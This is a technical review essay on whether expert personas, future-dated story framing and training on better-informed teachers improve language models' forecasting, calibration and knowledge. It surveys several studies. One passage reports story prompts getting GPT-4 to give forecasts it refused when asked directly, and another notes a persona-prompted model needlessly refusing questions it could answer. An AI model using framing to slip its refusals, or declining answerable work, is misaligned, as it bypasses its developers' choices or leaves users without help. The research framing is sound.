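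Developers often give a forecasting model a persona and useful information together. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for example, tells the model it is a superforecaster and supplies news articles about the question. Someone has to remove the persona and keep the articles to find out what the persona contributes.

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) tested expert personas in economic forecasting. GPT-4o answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using descriptions of 2,368 economists as personas. Every prompt also included the bank's latest press release and recent economic data. Removing these descriptions changed the average error by only 0.01 percentage points, well within chance (p = 0.31). The model was about as accurate as the human panel with or without them.

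The 2,368 simulated economists also agreed with one another far more than real ones do. Their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a typical standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 for the human panel. An ideal predictor of the survey's answers would have produced forecasts that varied about as much as the panel's. GPT-4o seems instead to have given nearly the same best guess under every name. That avoids some of the losses that come from sampling one expert's opinion at random, but it also means that 2,368 personas give a much narrower range of opinion than 2,368 people would.

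Two other results, however, show that the choice of persona can matter. According to Iadisernia and Camassa, Hansen and colleagues worked on the equivalent American survey and found that forecasts became less accurate when they replaced detailed biographies of the real participants with a generic forecaster. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), a general researcher persona predicted changes in the labour market better than an economics researcher persona did. But a comparison between two personas can't show that either is better than no persona.

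### Narrators who already know the result

A story set in the future goes further than a persona, since its narrator is supposed to know what happened. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested this in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. They asked for the winners of the 2022 Academy Awards, either directly or by asking for a scene of a family watching the ceremony on television. They listed the nominees in both prompts and ran each prompt 100 times.

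| Award | GPT-4 correct, asked directly | GPT-4 correct, in a story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the improvement came from getting GPT-4 to name a single nominee. When Pham and Cunningham asked directly about Best Actor, it did so in only 26 of 100 attempts, and 19 of those were right. In the rest, it refused or named several people. The eventual winner was therefore already its most common single answer, and the story mostly made it give a single answer more often. For Best Actress, the story seems to have also made the answers more accurate. The winner's share of the direct answers that named one person was only 22%, about what guessing among five nominees would give, compared with 42% in the story.

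Plenty of text from before September 2021 discussed these actors and their films, so a good guess was possible. Pham and Cunningham also asked for things that nothing in the training data could have revealed, such as winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in a college basketball tournament. Both models failed with both kinds of prompt. (These failures also make it less likely that the models had seen text from 2022, though they don't rule out that news of the Oscars had slipped in.)

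GPT-4 refused to forecast inflation when asked directly, but it wrote another story in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech in October 2022 and read out the inflation rate for each of the preceding months. The figures varied widely between attempts. For October 2021, most fell between 2.5% and 6.25%. On average, they were closer to the inflation American consumers expected than to actual inflation, even though the real Powell would have been reading official statistics.

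*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers a possible reason. In informal experience with GPT-3.5, the model tended to write future-dated text from the standpoint of someone living today, as if it were writing fiction. Adding true information helps only if the model can use it, and it didn't help much in the Powell story either. When Pham and Cunningham mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the prompt, GPT-4's forecasts of inflation and unemployment got worse.

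### Did the gains come from unused knowledge?

A plain persona such as "You are a world-class chemist" contains no information about chemistry, so any real gain from it comes from eliciting something the model already has, though it is harder to say what.

Subject expertise probably doesn't explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's gains, because all five expert personas helped and at most one could have matched the subject of any given question. The personas may have led the model to work more carefully or to give its answer in the required form. In the Oscars case, the story overcame GPT-4's reluctance to make predictions, which OpenAI may have trained into the model. Neither case looks much like that of the chess network Maia-2, where Jiao and colleagues could show that the network represented the board equally well at novice and expert settings.

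Basil and colleagues tested each question repeatedly, which provides a simple way to look for unused knowledge. If a model answers a question correctly in 5 of 25 attempts without a persona and in 20 with one, it could already reach the answer and the persona made it do so more often. The researchers found large effects on individual questions, but accuracy rose on some and fell on others, and these changes mostly cancelled out. To benefit, a user would have to know in advance which questions a persona will help with.

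### Why ignorant personas have more effect than expert ones

A model can give a wrong answer when asked to, even if it knows the right one, but no prompt can make it correctly answer a question that is beyond its ability. This explains some of the asymmetry, but not why expert personas fail even on questions the model sometimes gets right, where there is room to improve.

One explanation, in line with the persona selection model, is that developers already selected a competent character when they rewarded the assistant for correct answers. Nearly all the weight in the weighted average over writers would then already be on knowledgeable ones, so the word "expert" could add little more, while "toddler" could move a lot of it away. Lennart Meincke, one of Basil's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected personas to help a great deal when language models first appeared, but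 that "it matters less today". In Basil and colleagues' experiment, even the baseline prompt for the science questions described the model as "a very intelligent assistant".

If this explanation is right, expert personas should help base models more than the assistants built from them. Similarly, pushing Karvonen's chess network towards high skill helped much more after random opening moves than in ordinary games. None of the persona studies described here compared a base language model with its post-trained version, so the explanation is plausible but untested for language models.

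Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a persona diverts the model from recalling facts to following instructions about style. This fits the findings that longer descriptions did more harm on MMLU and more good on safety, and that irrelevant personas hurt about as much as matched ones. But if distraction were the only cause, a toddler persona should do no more harm than an expert persona described at similar length, and in Basil and colleagues' tests it usually did.

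I expect both mechanisms are at work, because a competent default explains why expert personas add so little and distraction explains why they sometimes do harm, especially in small models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals are an example of the wasted knowledge that Gao described. A real economist might well decline a question about physics, but the model could have answered it.

### What a direct test would look like

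The exam results don't test the claim that a persona can't supply an expert's information. An exam question contains everything an expert would need, apart from knowledge and reasoning that a model could have learned in training. Even a 20-point gain from expert personas would therefore not have weakened the information argument.

The forecasting studies come closer, but a superforecaster has both better technique and more news than the model, and a null result doesn't separate their effects. The models tested are also getting old, with the newest dating from 2025, and Hu and colleagues' dense models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

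A direct test needs cases whose answer depends on a fact that the experimenter can withhold or supply. Suppose an experimenter writes 400 descriptions of patients with chest pain and tells the model that 30% of such patients have heart disease. After finishing each description, the experimenter draws the patient's scan result at random, so the description can't reveal it. The model gets each case twice, once with the scan result and once without. Both times, it can give a diagnosis with a probability, or first ask for missing information for a small penalty.

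The prompts should include no persona, a cardiologist, a cardiologist who has not yet seen any results, a layperson, and an irrelevant persona with a description as long as the cardiologist's. The irrelevant persona would help detect the kind of disturbance that Hu and colleagues found. Running all the prompts on both a base model and the assistant built from it would also test whether post-training has already selected a competent character.

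Without the scan, no persona can push expected accuracy above 70%, so a score well above that would mean that the scan result had leaked into the prompt. The experiment is needed to find out whether a persona makes the model act as if it had seen the scan. Accuracy alone can miss this, as the following calculation for three possible models shows:

| Behaviour without the scan | Accuracy | Brier score |
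| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives heart disease a probability of 30% every time | 70% | 0.21 |
| Always answers "something else" and claims to be 95% sure | 70% | 0.27 |
| Picks heart disease for 30% of patients at random, and claims to be 95% sure of each diagnosis | 58% | 0.38 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but only the first one's answers acknowledge gaps in its information. Ideally, a model's output would request the scan whenever it was missing and never when it was already there, so the experimenter should compare the rates of requests in the two cases. Otherwise, a model whose output requested a scan every time would look better than it is.

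If the cardiologist persona raised accuracy only when the scan was present, it would be eliciting skill. If it made the model more confident and less likely to ask questions when the scan was missing, while the irrelevant persona did not, the model would be imitating someone better informed than itself. In that case, a prompt describing a cardiologist who has not seen any results should make the model ask for the scan more often than the original cardiologist prompt does, even though both name the same profession.

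## What happens when a model is trained to imitate a better-informed teacher?

A persona prompt moves a model towards an expert's behaviour for one conversation. Developers can make a similar change permanent by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. If experts wrote those examples, the model learns to answer as they did, and this affects its behaviour much more strongly than a line in a prompt. But the experts may have had information about each case that isn't available to the model, so a model fine-tuned on cardiologists' answers can have the same problem as one prompted to simulate a cardiologist.

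Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning can also add knowledge and skill to the model's weights. How much of the teacher's advantage the model gains depends on what that advantage was.

### Answers that contain unknown facts

The simplest case is a training answer whose writer knew more than the model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a car in Great Britain. If a training answer says where she was born and where she lived with her husband, but the base model never learned who she was, the model can't connect these details to anything it knows. It can still learn to answer such questions with a birthplace and a husband, and it may then invent them for other people it doesn't know.

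Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess", meaning the single distribution of answers that does best across all the unfamiliar training questions. A simulated expert's answers follow the same average over unseen facts. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to unfamiliar questions split evenly between B and C. On new questions that the model could answer, it favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its answers moved towards half B and half C. A second model, whose unfamiliar examples used all four letters equally, moved towards an even spread across the four.

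This suggests that an easy remedy is to change the training answers to questions the model can't answer. Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar examples in a trivia dataset with "I don't know", and the fine-tuned model then gave that answer more often as the questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model's refusals no longer depended on whether it knew the answer. So the labels have to match the gaps in the model's knowledge. An honest expert writes "I don't know" where the expert's knowledge has gaps, and these may differ from the model's.

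In an earlier paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model does learn the unknown facts. The model learned them more slowly than facts it already knew, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had previously got right. Stopping the training early avoided much of this damage. Both studies used models now several generations old, so they are better evidence of how the error arises than of how common it is in current assistants.

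### A rival explanation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model can produce false statements even without a gap in knowledge between it and the writers it imitates. Their explanation starts with pre-training, where a model can learn facts that follow no pattern, such as most people's birthdays, only by seeing them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The model could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but then it would predict its training text badly.

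Kalai and colleagues also argue that the errors survive later training because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only raise a model's score, so developers who use such tests to select models end up with ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question.

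Kang and colleagues had already run a small version of this experiment with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, but declined to answer them when doing so scored 0. A blind guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0, so each behavior was the best available under its scoring rule.

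However, scoring can't explain the drift towards B and C, because that model learned only by imitation, without having its answers scored. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model has gaps in its knowledge and why training leaves it guessing, while Kang and colleagues explain what form the guesses take.

### The same model, shown the answer

Human experts differ from a model in both knowledge and skill, so it is hard to tell which difference a fine-tuned model failed to make up. On-policy self-distillation, a training method that spread quickly in 2026, nearly removes the difference in skill by making the teacher a copy of the student. The student reads a maths problem and writes an attempt. The teacher reads the problem, a worked solution and the student's attempt, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities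 towards the teacher's. Robert and Qader (2026) stress in their review, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that this teacher is better informed than the student but no stronger.

The worked solution is privileged information because the student will have to work without it. By Weihs and colleagues' theorem about the imitation gap, a perfectly trained student's probabilities equal the teacher's, averaged over everything the student can't see. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) adds an exact expression for the difference that remains between student and teacher.

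Let $z$ be the text that the student sees and $R$ the privileged information. Write $q(a \mid z, R)$ for the teacher's probability of the next token $a$, $p(a \mid z)$ for the student's, and $\bar q(a \mid z)$ for the teacher's average over $R$. The penalty that training reduces is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it splits into two parts:

$$E_R\big[D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\big] = E_R\big[D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar q)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$$

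To see why, write $\log(q/p)$ as $\log(q/\bar q) + \log(\bar q/p)$. The second logarithm doesn't depend on $R$, so averaging over $R$ replaces the weight $q$ in front of it with $\bar q$. Training can bring the resulting term to zero by making the student match the average, $\bar q$. The first term doesn't contain $p$, so changing the student doesn't affect it. After averaging, it equals $I(A; R \mid z)$, the information that the teacher's choice of token carries about what the student can't see.

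For the patient with chest pain, suppose the teacher has seen the scan and always names the right condition. Since 30% of such patients have heart disease, the best student says "heart disease" with probability 0.3, and the leftover penalty is

$$-0.3 \log_2 0.3 - 0.7 \log_2 0.7 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

per diagnosis, however long the training lasts.

Hossain and colleagues also measured how much a worked solution helps the teacher. They cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the model finish them, with different texts added to the prompt. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

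| Added text | Failed attempts, 1.7B model | Failed attempts, 4B model | Correct attempts, 1.7B model | Correct attempts, 4B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Worked solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |

The teacher has a large advantage on attempts that were going wrong and nearly none on the others. About 70% of the training attempts never reached a right answer, mostly because they hit the length limit, so most of the teaching came from attempts on which the teacher relied most on the solution. Self-distillation raised the average score on three maths competitions by 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.98 for the 4-billion model and only 0.14 for the 8-billion model.

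Hossain and colleagues then trained only on attempts that had reached the right answer. They also replaced the teacher's worked solution with another of the model's own attempts, usually a failed one. The gains were then 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes. This fits the view that the unlearnable part of the teacher's advice does harm, but the comparison isn't quite equal, because the new method generates eight attempts at each problem and checks their answers to decide which to learn from.

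### Confidence without the evidence for it

A student that matches the teacher's average should be less certain than the teacher, because averaging over different answers spreads the probability out. But Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that in practice the student picks up the teacher's certainty. They asked models to end each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". A teacher that has read the correct solution can justifiably write a number near 1, and the student learns to do the same, although it has seen only the question.

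Part of the disagreement comes from the direction of the divergence. Zhang and colleagues study methods that minimise $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, with student and teacher the other way round. The best student then no longer takes the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities. It averages their logarithms:

$$p(a \mid z) \propto \exp\big(E_R[\log q(a \mid z, R)]\big)$$

Suppose the doctors who have seen the scan give the right diagnosis a probability of 99%. The first kind of training produces a student that gives heart disease a probability of about 30%, which is correct. The second kind produces one that gives it 14%. If the doctors are 99.9% sure, the student's figure falls to 6%. So it becomes surer that the patient is healthy as its teachers become surer of their diagnoses, even though nobody has told it anything more about the patient. (If the two conditions were equally common, both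 students would say 50%.)

Zhang and colleagues also point to a selection effect. Developers choose privileged information that helps the teacher, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student will. Even a student that learned the teacher's average confidence perfectly would still overestimate its own chance of success.

The measurements support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Zhang and colleagues applied two self-distillation methods to two models in two domains. In all eight cases, the model's stated confidence rose, but its accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. For example, Qwen3-8B initially answered 31% of science questions correctly, with an average confidence of 90%. After training with one of the methods, it answered 49% correctly, with an average confidence of 97%. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, so self-distillation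 didn't cause most of the problem.

Their remedy shows that confidence and skill can come from different sources. They had the student attempt each question several times, then replaced the confidence statement in the training text with the student's success rate on that question. Qwen3-8B's science accuracy stayed about the same, and its average confidence fell to 38%, which is slightly too low. The correct target for the student's confidence depends on the student's own results, which a better-informed teacher doesn't have.

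### A perfect teacher whose student learns nothing

In *PAST*, Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still leave the student unchanged. In their example, an answer is a string of $T$ binary digits and is correct if all the digits are the same. The student chooses each digit by tossing a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about once in 500 attempts when $T$ is 10. The teacher sees the student's finished string. When the teacher writes its own answer, it repeats the last digit of that string $T$ times, so it is always correct.

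In this example, training the student on the teacher's advice changes nothing. Half of the student's strings end in 0 and half in 1, whatever the earlier digits were, so at every position the teacher recommends 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The student already produces each digit half of the time.

A student could always succeed at this task without hidden information by writing any first digit and then repeating it. The teacher's advice never indicates this rule, because the teacher relies on a digit that the student hasn't written yet. Training on the student's own successful strings would teach the rule straight away, since every digit in them matches the first, but it is hard to find enough of these strings when $T$ is large.

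Feng and colleagues also prove a condition under which the student benefits from the teacher's advantage. The teacher's advice is first averaged over everything the student can't see. A small step towards this average improves the student if the average favours tokens from which the student is more likely to succeed when it finishes the answer by itself. By this measure, a clever first step has no value if only someone with the solution could follow it up, just as a chess sacrifice has no value to an amateur who can't follow it up.

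Their training method is meant to produce advice that meets this condition. The teacher is given the worked solution and the student's complete attempt. When the attempt was correct, the teacher learns not to change how the student writes. When it failed, the teacher learns by trial and error to reach the right answer from there, and is penalised for departing far from what the student would write. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.4% on three maths competitions, against 42.8% for ordinary self-distillation and 38.6% before training. Showing the teacher the student's attempt without also training the teacher added only about half a point to ordinary self-distillation. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.8 points in a single run, and one of the three scores fell.

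### What the student loses

Robert and Qader collected the problems that other groups had found by August 2026. Among these, Kaur and colleagues reported the largest loss, a relative drop in accuracy of up to 17% when they applied self-distillation to models that already reason at length before answering. Ordinary instruction-following models benefited from the same information that harmed these models.

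The likely reason resembles the missing medical test in the doctors' records. A reasoning model often writes "wait" or "maybe" before it checks a step or tries another approach. A teacher that has read the solution doesn't need to search for it, so it gives these words a lower probability, and the student learns to drop them. Without the solution, the student still needs the search that used to follow those words. Several groups have measured this effect, as Robert and Qader report, and one found that it did the most harm on problems unlike those in the training set.

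Self-distillation can also cause a loss that average scores don't show. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before and after this training. Its chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could usually solve but lost some of its less common ways of reaching a correct answer. A user who can check answers and try again would do better with the original model.

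The effect of helping the teacher depends on the kind of help. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, tested a stronger teacher with four kinds of help and with none. According to Robert and Qader, the student scored 63.0 on a general knowledge exam when its teacher saw nothing extra, 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when it saw hints about the steps without the worked calculations. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only when the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use. They rank the kinds of help by this rule, with the bare answer at the bottom, but warn that the evidence only partly supports the ranking. Almost all of the evidence comes from recent preprints on small models from one family, Qwen. The usual competition tests have 30 questions each, so one question is worth more than three points.

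A more basic doubt is whether the content of the help matters at all. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) varied what the teacher saw. The table shows the change in average maths accuracy for five models, by the number of tokens from each attempt used for training.

| What the teacher saw | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
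| Worked solution to the problem | +0.9 points | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Giving the teacher the right solution helped the student little more than giving it an irrelevant one. Li and colleagues also gave some teachers wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher had correct whole-number answers, and to between 40.8% and 42.2% when it had wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in both cases. The prompt clearly changed how the teacher scored the student's attempts, but when the teacher had wrong answers, the student's gains can't have come from absorbing correct ones.

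Some of the gains others have reported may therefore come from a change of style. Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning. When Li and colleagues paired a student in the short mode with a teacher in the long mode, the student's accuracy in the long mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. It rose to 55.4% when the teacher was not given a solution. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared teacher and student token by token. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the content of the solution accounted for only 30% of the difference between the two, and the format of the prompt accounted for most of the rest.

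In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the right solution helped the teacher a lot and an unrelated one didn't help at all. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, it made little difference to the student whether the teacher had the right solution or an unrelated one. These results are consistent if the teacher does use the solution, but a student without the solution can't learn most of what the teacher does with it.

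### Where a better-informed teacher helps

The strongest favourable evidence comes from tasks in which the model acts over many steps. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) wanted a small model to learn from a large one whose developer reveals its actions but hides its reasoning. They recorded successful runs by a DeepSeek model and put the actions into the teacher's prompt, either in full, as a bare list of the tools used, or as a hint that the small model wrote for itself. Teacher and student were again the same network. They trained it in both roles at once, rewarding it for completing the task and penalising it when its behaviour in the two roles diverged.

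At test time, the student had none of this help and faced tasks it hadn't trained on. In Travel Planner, it had to plan a trip that satisfied a list of constraints, and τ-Bench retail simulated customer service in a shop. In the comparison method, the student first learned to copy the DeepSeek model's full reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning. The figures are for Qwen3-8B, and each column gives the new method's best result across its three versions.

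| Training | Travel Planner | τ-Bench retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Copying full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Better-informed teacher, actions only | 44.1% | 31.1% |

On Travel Planner, the student nearly matched the DeepSeek model, which scored 45.0%. The advantage in the shop is less certain because it is smaller than the variation between runs of the comparison method.

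The privileged information here differs from a scan because the student can look some of it up. In one recorded run, the first step is to look up a customer's number from an email address. The teacher is given this step in advance, but the student can make the same request and read the reply, so it needs to learn to look the number up, not to store it in its weights. The reward also discourages skipping the lookup, because a student that acted as if it already had the number would fail the task and receive no reward. Li and colleagues' and Hossain and colleagues' students had no such reward during self-distillation, so the two kinds of experiment differ in reward as well as in the type of information.

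Penaloza and colleagues found that their method usually worked less well when the extra information made the teacher act very differently from the student. The information also helped only if the teacher could use it. In some cases the recorded actions made the small model worse at first, and it improved only after training taught it to use them.

In robotics, a teacher's extra information sometimes adds nothing to what the student can observe. Robert and Qader describe a self-driving system in which a program that is given the exact position of everything on the road teaches a second program that has only a camera. This works because the camera picture shows where things are, so the second program can learn to find them.

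Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCuR*, built the same situation for language models that answer questions about pictures. They gave the teacher a written cue about the relevant part of the picture, such as a relation between two lines in a diagram, in place of the answer. In the ideal case the cue $S$ is completely determined by the picture and question $X$. The leftover penalty is then zero:

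$$I(A; S \mid X) = 0$$

Their 2- and 8-billion-parameter students scored 1.19 and 1.24 points higher across seven tests than students whose teacher saw the answers. These students also had an added component for gathering visual evidence, so it is hard to credit the cues with the whole difference. The 8-billion-parameter student still scored 59.39, below the 60.76 of the model it started from, while reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 65.35. Cues that the student could in principle find for itself did less harm than answers, but training with them was still not worthwhile at this size.

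### Missing information or missing skill?

The worked solution to a maths problem is hidden from the student, just as the scan is, and the equation for the leftover penalty applies to both in the same way. But a maths problem determines its answer, whereas a patient's description doesn't determine what the scan shows. A student that could solve every problem would therefore lose nothing by not seeing the solutions, except their exact wording. A student that can't solve them lacks skill, which training can supply if the teacher's advice consists of steps that the student could have found and can carry on from.

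One way to tell the two apart is to compare models of different sizes. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the student's own recovery from failed attempts rose from 37% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 50% in the 4-billion one, and the teacher's lead shrank from 40 points to 17. The larger model could work out more of the solution's information for itself. If the teacher's lead came from information in scans that couldn't be inferred from the descriptions, it would stop shrinking once the student had extracted everything the descriptions contained.

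Yu and colleagues use a more direct test when the teacher is a stronger model. They show the teacher and student the same hints and look at where their predictions still differ, which should reflect a difference in skill rather than information. When they left out the 20% of tokens with the largest remaining differences, training produced only about half of its usual gain after 100 steps. Leaving out a random 20% barely changed the gain. Giving hints only to the teacher helped the student slightly at first, then made it worse. Their method uses the differences that remain with shared hints to decide how strongly the student should follow the teacher at each token. It beat ordinary training with the same teacher by 7.5 points across eight language tests.

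This test can't detect a skill that the student needs only because it lacks the hints. Once both models have seen the scan, neither has a reason to order one, so their predictions about ordering a scan agree, even though the student will have to order one when it works without the hints.

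## What does give a simulated expert the information it lacks?

When a simulated expert acts without knowing a relevant fact, it may then carry on as if it knew it. Training can correct this false belief without teaching the model the fact, so that it guesses as badly as before but no longer expects its guesses to be right. To learn the fact, the model needs evidence about the case at hand from the user, a tool or the results of its own attempts.

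### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues built a game in which the two cures have different effects. A padlock has 15 two-position switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, while the last five change. The experts in the training records know the whole code, so they flip each wrong switch once and need at most 15 moves. The records include the starting positions, the flips and a marker for success, but not the code.

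A small transformer trained on these records can learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has dealt with the last switches. In a version with only three unknown switches, a model that flips them one after another has tried four of the eight possible settings, yet it then predicts with near certainty that the lock is open.

Douglas and colleagues measured this error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the success marker and the correct ones. For scale, a model that assigns probability 1 to an event with a true probability of 1/4 scores ln 4, or 1.386. They then let the model play, labelled the games in which the lock stayed shut as failures, and trained it further on these games. For comparison, they trained another model only on games with random flips.

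| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on experts' games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random games | not given | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the delusion, but the model opened hardly any more locks. The percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 10,240 games, and if that was the sample size, the gain of 0.8 percentage points could well be due to chance.

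A simple count suggests why. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches at most once passes through at most 6 of their 32 settings, and so opens at most 18.75% of locks. Both models opened slightly fewer. A player without the code should keep flipping, since 31 well-chosen flips cover all 32 settings. No expert ever had to do this, so the original records contain no example of it. Douglas and colleagues expect a retrained model to try more combinations when prompted for success, but the main result shows little sign of that.

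The delusion fades because the model's flips in its own games, unlike an expert's flips, don't depend on the code. Counting how often success follows a flip in the model's games therefore gives the probability for an intervention, $P(o \mid do(a))$, which can't be calculated from the experts' games. There has to be a real lock whose code was drawn independently, and someone has to record whether it opened, but nobody has to reveal the code.

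The experiment shows that a model can lose its delusion and still lack information. It gives little evidence of how often language models have either problem, because Douglas and colleagues designed the game to produce the delusion. They did not test any large language models, and their proof that retraining works covers simpler cases than a long conversation.

### An expert who corrects the model

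If an informed expert is available during training, the model can learn from corrections as well as from results. Ortega and colleagues call their version counterfactual teaching. It goes as follows:

1. A program draws the hidden fact $\theta$ and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives its probabilities for the expert's next action, and the program samples an action from them.
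3. The expert names the action they would have taken at this point. The penalty for the model is larger the less probability it gave to that answer.
4. The program carries out the model's action, and only this action and its real result enter the model's context. The model is also trained to predict the result.
5. The cycle starts again at step 2.

The expert's answer is counterfactual because nobody acts on it. Suppose the player of prize-or-frog gets a second turn. The model opens box 1 at random and finds the frog, and the expert, who knows where the prize is, says "box 2". After many such games, the model learns that a frog in one box means the prize is in the other. Recordings of experts can't teach this because experts never open the box with the frog.

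During this training, the actions in the model's context come from a player who didn't know $\theta$, so they contain no evidence about it beyond what the observations already gave. The best predictor learns to ignore them as evidence and approaches

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_1), \dots, do(a_t), o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

which is the correct calculation from the bandit example.

Roboticists had been using a similar procedure for a different purpose. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A student first learns from the expert's runs. Then, over several rounds, the student acts by itself, the expert labels every situation the student gets into with the right action, and the student trains on all the data collected so far.

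DAgger is meant to stop small errors from compounding. A student driver who drifts towards the edge of the road sees views the expert never had, and so makes more mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that a student who errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert encounters can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. DAgger reduces the bound to about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the student encounters, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. With the same numbers and $u$ equal to 1, the bound is about one mistake.

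A student that could predict the expert perfectly would never drift, so it would have little need for DAgger. Ortega and colleagues point out that no student can do this when the expert acts on a hidden fact. They want the expert's corrections to fix the student's mistaken inferences from its own past actions, which would occur even if every situation in the game were familiar.

Recordings can't replace the live expert. Suppose a recorded expert opened box 2 and the model, replaying that game, opens box 1. The recording doesn't show what was in box 1 or what the expert would have done next. Switching to another recording that begins with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different box in that game. Ortega and colleagues stress that this would be true even if the data contained every possible sequence. Getting further requires assumptions about what the expert knew,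 and they say that how to build such assumptions into training is an open problem.

Language models also pose a practical difficulty, because the same word can come from the user or from the model. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word the model generates as a different symbol from the same word supplied by the user. A sequence of three words with two options each then has 64 possible histories instead of 8, and the model has to learn what follows each one. Chat software already marks whose turn it is, but the mark helps only if training leads the model to treat words from the two sources differently.

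Counterfactual teaching also doesn't show a model how to get information it lacks, which matters for one-off decisions. A cardiologist who has seen the scan would always answer with a diagnosis, so a model taught this way would still score only 0.58 on the patients with chest pain. It would learn properly from any results it received, but it wouldn't have been taught to seek them.

### When experience can make up for the missing fact

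In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) worked out when an imitator can eventually match a better-informed expert by gathering information as it acts. They ran a version of the bandit game with five arms, one of which is correct. After each pull, the player gets feedback on whether the arm was correct, but the feedback is sometimes wrong. The expert knows the correct arm and usually pulls it.

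The experiment compared an off-policy learner, which reads its history as if the expert had produced it, with an on-policy learner, which treats its own pulls as interventions. After 2,000 pulls, the on-policy learner did as well as the expert at every setting where the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner succeeded at some settings and failed completely at others that were only slightly different. When it failed, it chose an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in one game out of five.

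The odds calculation from the earlier bandit explains these sudden changes. Suppose the off-policy learner has settled on a wrong arm. Let $p$ be the probability that the expert pulls the correct arm, $q = (1-p)/4$ the probability for each other arm, and $e$ the error rate of the signal. In an average round, the logarithm of the odds of the wrong arm over the correct one changes by

$$(p - q)\ln\frac{p}{q} \;-\; (p + q)(1 - 2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

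The first term comes from the predictor treating its own pulls as the expert's, and the second comes from the signals. If their sum is positive, the mistake can last forever.

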